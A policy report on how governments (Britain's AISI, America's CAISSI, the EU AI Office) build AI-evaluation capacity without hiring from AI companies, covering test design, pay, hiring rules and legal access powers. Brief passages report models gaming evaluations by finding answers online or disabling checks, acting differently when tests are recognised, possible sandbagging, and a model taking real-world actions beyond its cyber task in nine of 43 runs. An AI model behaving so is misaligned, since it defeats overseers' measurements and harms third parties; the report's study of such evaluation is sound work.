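# Building government technical capacity in AI without hiring from AI companies

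## What government AI evaluators do, and who does it now

A government AI evaluator is a public body, or a team inside one, that tests artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards and passes the results to ministers or regulators. It works mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few AI companies, or developers, train these models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Britain opened the first state body for this work, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

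Companies run such tests on their own models, but they also earn money from those models, so a government has reason not to rely on their results alone. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) gives further reasons for government testing. Repeated testing gives officials early notice of new abilities, and a state body can bring national security expertise to the work. AISI's staff did not think the science mature enough for certification, so a good result does not establish that a model is safe.

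Few people can do this work, and many of them learned it at the companies whose models they would be testing. This report calls people with that background lab alumni. It calls recruiting experienced staff directly from AI companies into government lateral hiring, and compares every other route with it. Some of the other routes also bring people in, for example through a fellowship or a secondment, a temporary assignment in which a person works for government while keeping a post elsewhere. Others use existing institutions, such as security agencies or a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a US research body that a contractor runs for a government sponsor and that can do only limited outside work. A government can also use a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside both government and the developer that tests models or reviews safety claims. The route furthest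 from in-house evaluation is delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a company's own staff, or a body the company pays, find that a product meets the rules.

### One evaluation, step by step

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April but withheld from the public because it feared the harm the model could do to computer networks. AISI's published account, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, is still a useful example of what evaluators do, though stronger models have since appeared.

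Evaluators first choose a risk, then trace how something a model can do could lead to harm. They specify who the attacker is, what that person cannot do alone, and which of the missing pieces a model might supply. For Mythos, the harm was a break-in to a company's network. The choice of attacker affects the test because a model will give different help to prompts that imitate a novice than to prompts that imitate a trained hacker. Tracing these paths in detail often requires secret information about threats, so staff from the intelligence agencies help with this work.

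The next step is to build the test. AISI used two kinds for Mythos. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag", which tests one skill at a time. Real attacks chain dozens of steps together, so AISI also built a cyber range, an imitation corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the designers grouped the steps into nine milestones and scored progress by milestone. This partial credit lets evaluators see models improving before one completes the whole attack, whereas an all-or-nothing test would give no warning.

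The AI Security Institute (AISI) has little time to test a model before its release, so it tries to finish its test design, and even a draft of the report, before the model arrives. In 2024 it estimated that a light round of automated tests would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Full expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, could take several weeks.

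Next, evaluators need more access to the model than an ordinary user has. They want a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and the ability to switch off other safeguards and fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen tasks). They also want to talk to the company's own testers and see their results. In return, they must protect commercial secrets, and AISI uses restricted name lists and code names for each company and each test. In Britain, companies provide this access voluntarily. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. Five months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times' finding that no company had previously withheld a major model from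 AISI before launch.

The next task is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. On the cyber range, Mythos ran as an agent. Software gave it hacking tools, then repeatedly carried out its commands and returned the results, up to a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Its performance was still improving at that limit, so the published score is better read as a lower bound on its ability. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which good elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It also calls the work "part science, part craft", with methods that transfer poorly from one model to the next.

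Elicitation can also go wrong by overstating what a model can do, which happens when an evaluator adjusts the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. The remedy is to use separate questions for tuning and scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, published guidance on this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, unseen until the end, for the reported result.

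Scoring a capture-the-flag task is easy, since the model either finds the flag or does not. Answers to open-ended questions, such as how to fix a failing laboratory procedure, are harder to score. Subject experts write a rubric, a second model grades the answers against it, and humans mark a sample to check the grader. Someone also has to read the logs, because models sometimes score well by searching for the answers online or by disabling a check they cannot pass, and an average score would not show this.

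Mythos succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It finished all 32 steps of the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten attempts is a small sample, and with three successes a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The range also had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Mythos failed on a second range, which imitates industrial control equipment. That failure is also hard to interpret, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part and never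 reached the industrial part.

The last step is advice. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Two days later, two ministers cited the test in a letter to the country's business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They added AISI's estimate that frontier cyber abilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, and urged companies to get basic protections in place. That is very fast for a government. But the letter left out the caveat about undefended networks, and keeping such caveats in advice as it passes to ministers is a skill in itself. Parliament waited longer. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

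The steps call for quite different people, and only some of them need to know how companies train frontier models.

| Step | Main skills | Is knowledge of frontier training needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a risk | Threat intelligence; biology, chemistry or network security | No |
| Building the test | The same subject knowledge, plus software engineering | Somewhat, to judge whether test items have leaked into training data |
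| Getting access | Negotiation, law, information security | Yes, to know which versions and controls to ask for |
| Elicitation | Machine-learning engineering, practice on many models | Yes, more than anywhere else |
| Scoring | Statistics, subject knowledge, patient reading of logs | Little |
| Interpreting the result | Research judgement, threat analysis | Yes, to tell a real inability from a poor set-up |
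| Advising | Plain writing, a sense of how officials decide | Only where the advice concerns rules on training |

Interpretation belongs with elicitation because a low score has many possible causes. The model may lack the ability, the prompt may suit a different model, the hosting company may be running a degraded version, or the model may behave differently when the input looks like a test. Someone who has watched models change during training is more likely to guess the right cause. It is less clear how much of this knowledge the AI Security Institute (AISI) gets from the companies today. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained, while AISI's website describes "privileged access to their development approaches". These could both be true if the companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the training details.

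### The three main bodies

AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mandate is to test models, research safeguards and inform government, and it has no regulatory power. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell lead AISI and wrote their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

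AISI appears to have shrunk while its technical team grew. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave the institute's own count for August 2025 as around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. A June 2026 job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, gave approximately 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. Taken at face value, the whole reduction fell on policy, operations and other non-technical posts, and the technical share rose from a little over a third to about half. The technical figure matters more for judging capacity. Neither source defines who counts as staff, so a change in counting could also explain the overall drop. The New York Times' figure of "roughly 100 employees", from May 2026, seems to cover only technical staff.

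The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), previously the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and before that the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department and evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, but its mandate leans towards industry and competition. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed in March include spreading AI through the US economy and tracking Chinese progress.

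CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026. The think tank IFP has put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, still far below AISI's. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment in July to raise the budget to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the centre would need.

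CAISI has no permanent director. NIST's head, Arvind Raman, has filled in since July, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The centre formally answers to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that its officials now report informally to a White House office. This is consistent with *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), which described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, and the centre's recent decision to stop publishing its research does not ease that concern. Others expect that closeness to the president will bring the centre attention and perhaps money.

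The EU AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It is the only regulator of the three, and has had the power to demand information and access since August 2026. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. In autumn 2025 the Office had just over 125 people and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, so it grew by perhaps half as much as the Commission intended. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed 200. Transformer put the Office's funding at €46.5 million and found that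 the posts of safety-unit head and lead scientific adviser were still empty in autumn 2025. The Office therefore has the legal power to compel disclosure, but a smaller technical team than the evaluator in London, which lacks that power.

### Why lab alumni divide opinion, and how to compare the alternatives

Some people want governments to build technical capacity without relying on former AI company employees, because they may keep financial or personal ties to the firms they test, there are too few of them, and the companies can always hire them back. Others think nothing replaces experience inside an AI company. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that designing good rules takes "people who understand the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment".

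This report compares the routes on five measures. One is cost per productive expert-year, which is total spending on a person divided by the years in which that person does expert work unaided. If a recruit costs £120,000 a year, needs a year of training and stays for three years in total, the government spends £360,000 for two productive years, or £180,000 each. If the same recruit leaves after eighteen months, the government has spent £180,000 for half a productive year, and the cost per productive year doubles to £360,000.

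Speed is the time from the decision to build a capacity until its people do useful work without help. Depth is how much of an evaluation they can carry out alone, from running somebody else's test on a public model, which requires the least depth, to drawing out the full ability of an unreleased model and arguing with its developer about what the result means. Independence is the freedom to reach and report a finding that the company or the government of the day would not welcome. A shareholding can compromise it, as can reliance on a company's goodwill for access or a reporting line that runs through a politician's office. Retention is how long people stay and how much remains when they leave, in the form of written methods, working software and colleagues who can take over the next test.

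## What hiring from AI companies costs and delivers

A researcher who leaves an AI company to work for a government evaluator usually takes a very large pay cut. Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing in November 2026 give an idea of how large. The company spent $1.7 billion on staff between July and September, or about $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Stock awards made up $1.1 billion of that (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, a Chinese-language account of the same filing). Even without the stock, the company was spending roughly $450,000 a year on each of its 5,300 employees.

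| Employer | Annual amount per person | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $1.3 million | July to September 2026, scaled to a year | Average cost of all staff: salary, bonus, benefits, payroll tax and stock |
| OpenAI | $1.5 million | 2025 | Average stock award alone |
| US government, ordinary pay scale | At most $195,200 | 2025 | Salary |
| US government, with bonuses | At most $250,600 | 2025 | Salary, awards and bonuses together |
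| AISI, technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $88,000 to $196,000) | 2026 | Salary and allowance, before pension |
| EU AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000 | Autumn 2025 | Advertised salary, lightly taxed |

The OpenAI figure comes from *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). The American caps come from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for a think tank that wants the government to pay more. The company averages include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, so they are only a rough guide to what a good evaluator could earn. Still, AISI's top salary is nearly equal to the American salary cap, and both are less than a sixth of what Anthropic spends per employee on average.

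Annual pay also leaves out most of the wealth at stake. At the listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic employees' options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per worker, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). These figures are before tax and the cost of exercising options. Early joiners also pull the average up. At least 400 of them stood to hold $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Employees who leave early usually forfeit their unvested stock, and Mahmood notes that American conflict-of-interest rules can force a recruit to sell most of what remains. But the listing could also help governments, because someone who already has $40 million can afford to take a civil servant's salary. It is too early to know how many will choose to.

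The recruit bears most of this loss, and the government pays relatively little. At the top of AISI's scale, salary and pension contributions come to about £167,000 a year. If the recruit does expert work from the start, that is also roughly the cost per productive expert-year, slightly less than the £180,000 for the cheaper recruit in the earlier example, who needs a year of training. Lateral hiring is therefore good value for each person a government can get, but few people accept.

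### The rules that let governments hire specialists

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays up to £145,000 by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. At the top level in its 2026 job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, almost half the total. A 2025 advertisement, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, listed the same total with a lower base of £68,770. The increase in the base was worth about £1,700 a year to a recruit at that level, because AISI pays pension contributions only on the base.

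Besides pay, slow recruitment was a problem, because civil service posts in Britain normally go through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this recruitment, can make exceptions under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, either because the needs of the service justify them or to support a government employment scheme. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI approached the regulator in 2024. Its parent department argued that the team had to be running quickly and needed skills that did not exist elsewhere in government.

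The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let AISI recruit a small number of people without open competition, as long as the type of role and selection method stayed within agreed limits. Candidates had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report regularly on how it used the exceptions. As the reports came in, the Commission raised the number it allowed, and it has since extended the arrangement to other organisations. It also publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (roughly director level) and above, so the published list probably leaves out most of AISI's researchers.

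The regulator is describing its own scheme, and it doesn't say how many people were hired or give any measure of how good they were. AISI's growth to more than 100 technical staff is better evidence that the arrangement worked, although the allowance must have helped too.

In the United States, agencies can hire AI specialists quickly but are limited in what they can pay them. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment rules, has given agencies "direct-hire authority" for technical AI roles through 2028, which lets them skip most of the usual ranking and selection procedure. Agencies can also pay bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with the Office's approval. But salary and bonuses together cannot exceed $250,600 unless the Office grants a special rate called critical position pay. Mahmood thinks that choosing among candidates has become easier and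 that attracting them is now the greater challenge.

NIST, the American centre's parent agency, has a stronger hiring power. Under the U.S. Code's *Hiring critical technical experts* (2024), the Commerce Secretary can appoint scientists and engineers there without following the normal laws on hiring and pay. Their basic pay can go as high as the vice-president's salary, which was about $290,000 in 2025. The power covers at most 15 people across all of NIST, which also does a lot of work outside AI, and it expires in August 2027.

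Congress is considering two bills that would keep it going. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the committee approved 29 to 0 in June, would give the centre 15 such posts of its own, with the same pay ceiling. A Senate bill, summarised in congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would extend NIST's existing power through 2035.

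Neither change would help much without a larger budget. Fifteen experts at the ceiling would cost more than $4 million in basic pay, over two-fifths of the centre's $10 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He said that people able to test models could easily earn more in industry, and that he hoped to bring them in for "tours of duty". The House bill authorises $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, expects the centre to need about five times as much.

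### Time to hire, and Brussels' smaller pool

People recruited by AI companies have come to expect fast hiring. The Civil Service Commission wrote that people in this field normally go from application to their first day in one week. The AI Security Institute's process would be hard to fit into a week. According to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, technical candidates submit a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments, and then have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership.

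AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, so it can recruit from the United States. Security vetting affects which tests these recruits can work on more than whether AISI can hire them, because not every role needs clearance. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher arriving from San Francisco could therefore start work on many projects but might wait years to join one that uses secret intelligence.

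The EU AI Office has a harder time hiring. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that the office took several months to hire, long enough for candidates to accept other jobs. It fills many specialist posts with contract agents, who are temporary staff on fixed pay grades, so it has little room to raise an offer. Staff must be EU citizens. The office also faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was a political wish and not a formal rule.

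These conditions shrink an already small pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that European AI experts often move to the United States for the pay, or prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. The posts also call for unusual combinations of skills. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant even though applications had closed in December 2024.

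The Office has nevertheless hired some strong people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But at least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025, so the Office competes for staff with another government as well as with the companies. Higher pay alone would not solve its problems while the citizenship rule, the location and the long wait remain.

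### What experience at an AI company supplies

Lab alumni are most distinctive for their experience of training models at scale. Companies release finished models, but people who have worked on a large training run have also seen the intermediate versions, the failed runs and the abilities that appeared or vanished after a change in the data. They are therefore better able to explain why a model scores poorly on a test. Academics can learn much of this from smaller models, but some problems appear only in models too large for universities to afford.

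Alumni also know methods the companies have not published. They normally still owe their former employer confidentiality, so a government cannot simply ask them to write those methods down, but they can still use what they know to recognise when a developer's answer is incomplete. Where an outsider might ask whether a company has tested if its model can help with cyberattacks, someone who has done that work would ask which version the company tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts the model got and what happened to the runs left out of the report. Harry Law, the former DeepMind researcher who defended such expertise to Transformer, also gave examples from rule-making, such as where to set a threshold for computing power or how to specify that a model can be audited.

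This knowledge goes out of date quickly. A researcher who left a company two years ago knows how it trained models that are now far behind the frontier. General skills last much longer, but the rapid change in methods suggests that a government gains more from hiring a few people every year than from hiring many at once.

It also matters what the person did at the company. Most of Anthropic's 5,300 employees do not train models, so having worked there is by itself little evidence that someone can. Much of an evaluator's work also requires knowledge that no AI company teaches. A machine-learning engineer usually cannot tell whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, or which armed group is trying to obtain them. It takes a lawyer to draft a demand for documents that will survive a court challenge. Inspectors need to know how to preserve evidence and question reluctant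 staff, and governments already employ people who do this in other industries.

AISI has shown that a government can hire senior people from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving came from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that freedom from ordinary bureaucracy had helped it grow. But AISI's careers page now describes Irving as its former chief scientist, and Leung has also stepped back. Three years is a respectable stay in this field, but a government that depends on such people will have to replace its technical leaders often.

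### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, as the American centre was then called. Burns was out in less than a week. The department said it had selected somebody else while Burns was still going through "the onboarding process" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Associated Press, in a story on ABC News, reported that Burns was hired and then fired within days. MeriTalk cited the Washington Post's finding that Burns was removed after the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. If that is right, the Commerce Department had chosen a director whose background the White House considered disqualifying.

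Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Although the administration was reluctant to employ a former Anthropic researcher, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview model in the same weeks.

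The replacement, Chris Fall, came from government science and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, and Fall held technical meetings in Washington during the dispute, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV. Axios' *Scoop* reported that a Commerce official then said the appointment had always been meant to be temporary. However, the April announcement had called Fall the "next Director" and praised the "scientific leadership" he would bring. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by November.

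Neither case is evidence about whether an industry candidate or a government scientist makes a better director. Burns had no time to run the centre. Fall had three months, during a political dispute, and nobody has published an assessment of the centre's work in that period.

The episode is much better evidence of political risk. Burns lost the job within days over a former employer's quarrel with the government, although Burns's technical record had not changed. Someone from a company in better standing might have kept the job, but companies fall in and out of favour, and a recruit cannot know which will be next. Anyone now thinking of giving up stock for a senior post in Washington has to allow for the chance of losing the post just as quickly. Choosing a career science official removed the tie to Anthropic but still did not give the centre a stable leader. For the technical staff below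 the director, a government can at least spread the risk by recruiting from several companies and from outside them, so that it does not lose the whole team over one quarrel.

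## Legal powers to obtain information and model access

A government that cannot recruit from AI companies can still require them to share what their staff know. The EU has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, has been able to fine developers that withhold information about a frontier model or refuse to let officials test it. California requires developers to disclose information but has no power to test their models, and New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Britain's AISI and the American CAISI get information and model access only if the companies agree.

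### What the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand

The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of the most advanced ones, which may pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, these developers must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Four articles of the Act allow the Commission to check that they do.

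Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents the Act obliges it to keep, such as technical documentation, and for any other information needed to judge compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline and specify the information it wants. The last requirement matters here because a developer can answer a badly specified request truthfully and still leave out the important part.

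Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the answers under Article 91 are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, from the panel or elsewhere, so the AI Office does not need every skill on its own staff. The developer must provide access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the evaluator's software send prompts to the model, or through other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so a demand for them would have to rely on the phrase about other means.

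Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. Settling saves time, but Commission staff still have to judge whether the promised changes would work.

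Article 101 sets fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. The same ceiling applies to developers that ignore an information request or refuse access. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these failures, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, but those figures come from Article 99, which deals with misleading information given to national authorities. A developer that hides a bad test result therefore risks as large a fine as one that never ran the test, provided the Commission can show intent or negligence.

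Articles 91 to 93 do not give the Commission power to interview a company's staff or inspect its offices. The Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market, so it is also unclear how far the Commission's powers extend to a model that a company uses only internally. However, developers must tell the Commission once they know that a model in development will count among the most advanced, so the AI Office should at least hear of such models early.

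### How the Commission has used these powers

The Commission has so far preferred talking with developers to using its formal powers. In the year before August 2026, AI Office staff held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how each company assesses and reduces risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says that in one important way "nothing changes in August". The formal powers are for cases that dialogue fails to settle. The Commission's announcement of 2 August mentioned no information request, evaluation or fine under the four articles. The law firm Wilson Sonsini told clients to prepare for formal requests, but found it hard to predict how the office would act. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

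Starting with a dialogue makes sense because engineers probably explain more in a meeting than lawyers will in a formal reply, and officials who are still learning the subject can ask follow-up questions. However, the fine for incomplete or misleading information applies to requests under Article 91, so a developer probably faces no fine for a vague answer in a dialogue. Outsiders also cannot see what the dialogues achieve.

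The Commission has acted faster under other laws. The Digital Services Act began to apply to large online platforms in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened another investigation into X in January 2026, over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. That harm was visible to anyone, but a model's hidden ability to help with a cyberattack is not, so the AI Office needs technical staff even to know when to open a case. Christoph adds that the platform team had more people and could draw on years of competition cases.

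The office has been adding expertise from outside the companies. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist known for work on verifying that AI systems behave as intended, took the post of lead scientific adviser, which was vacant in autumn 2025. The Scientific Panel has held its first meeting. The office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which could be an easy way to learn what information to request. The safety unit's technical strength is "particularly in cybersecurity", according to the parliamentary reply that Pisonero Hernández reported. That expertise is more useful for judging claims about hacking than claims about how training shaped a model's behaviour.

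### Weaker duties in America, and access by agreement

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which addresses some of what the EU Act leaves uncertain. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

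Amendments negotiated by the governor brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's text. The act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Body or law | What a developer must disclose | Can officials demand to test a model? | Highest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and answers on request | Yes | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers since August 2026 |
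| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, summaries of internal risk | No | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
| UK, AISI | Nothing by law | No, only by agreement | None | Not applicable |
| US, CAISSI | Nothing by law | No, only by agreement | None | Not applicable |

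California's maximum fine is less than Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year. The state's law probably influences developers more through publicity than through fines, because journalists, investors and rival companies can read what a developer publishes.

Evaluators have often obtained more through the voluntary agreements than through any of these laws so far. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the American centre test major new models before and after release, and AISI has tested models without their usual safeguards. But a company can stop providing access, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, and neither government had a legal remedy. A bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make testing compulsory through the Energy Department.

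### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

An evaluator with only the public interface can show that a model can do a task, but can rarely show that it cannot. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had API access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged it unlikely that the model could reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement also drew on trends from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

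Removing a model's safeguards lets an evaluator measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. AISI tested Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With the safeguards on, the model might have refused the task, and AISI would have learned about the safeguards but little about the model. A test without safeguards cannot show how well they work, so a regulator judging a product needs access to both versions.

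Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide this text or show users only a summary. An evaluator who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a low score reflects the model's actual ability. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits this review with helping to determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and with detecting many cases of cheating. The method works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

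Access to the weights would let a government train the model further to draw out hidden abilities, and study its internal activity directly. The government could also keep a fixed copy, so that the company could not change the model during a test. An evaluator needs more for this level of access than for any other: a lot of computing power, strong protection against theft, and engineers who know how to use the weights. Without those engineers, a regulator would take on the security risk of holding the weights but be unable to use them.

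Evaluators cannot learn some things from the model itself, such as whether test questions leaked into the training data or what the company decided after an alarming result, and need documents and people to find out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Early in 2026, although no law required it, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents that companies use internally.

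The deepest access yet began in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, a month after the company signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators. Six METR employees got company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR could freely publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so readers could not check that evidence themselves.

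*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Legal powers would fix that weakness. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission could demand most of what METR has received, except the interviews and desk space.

### Whether disclosure can replace experts

The argument for relying on disclosure is that a company already knows how it trained its model, which tests it ran and which of them went badly, while an outsider could spend months rediscovering a fraction of this. It seems sensible to require the company to explain these things, penalize it for leaving anything out, and have the government read the result. The company then also pays for the staff who do the explaining.

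Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much a developer can disclose. It runs to 186 pages, most of which an outside team could not have written. Its section on misalignment, which broadly means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, makes eight numbered claims and then lists limitations, including the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

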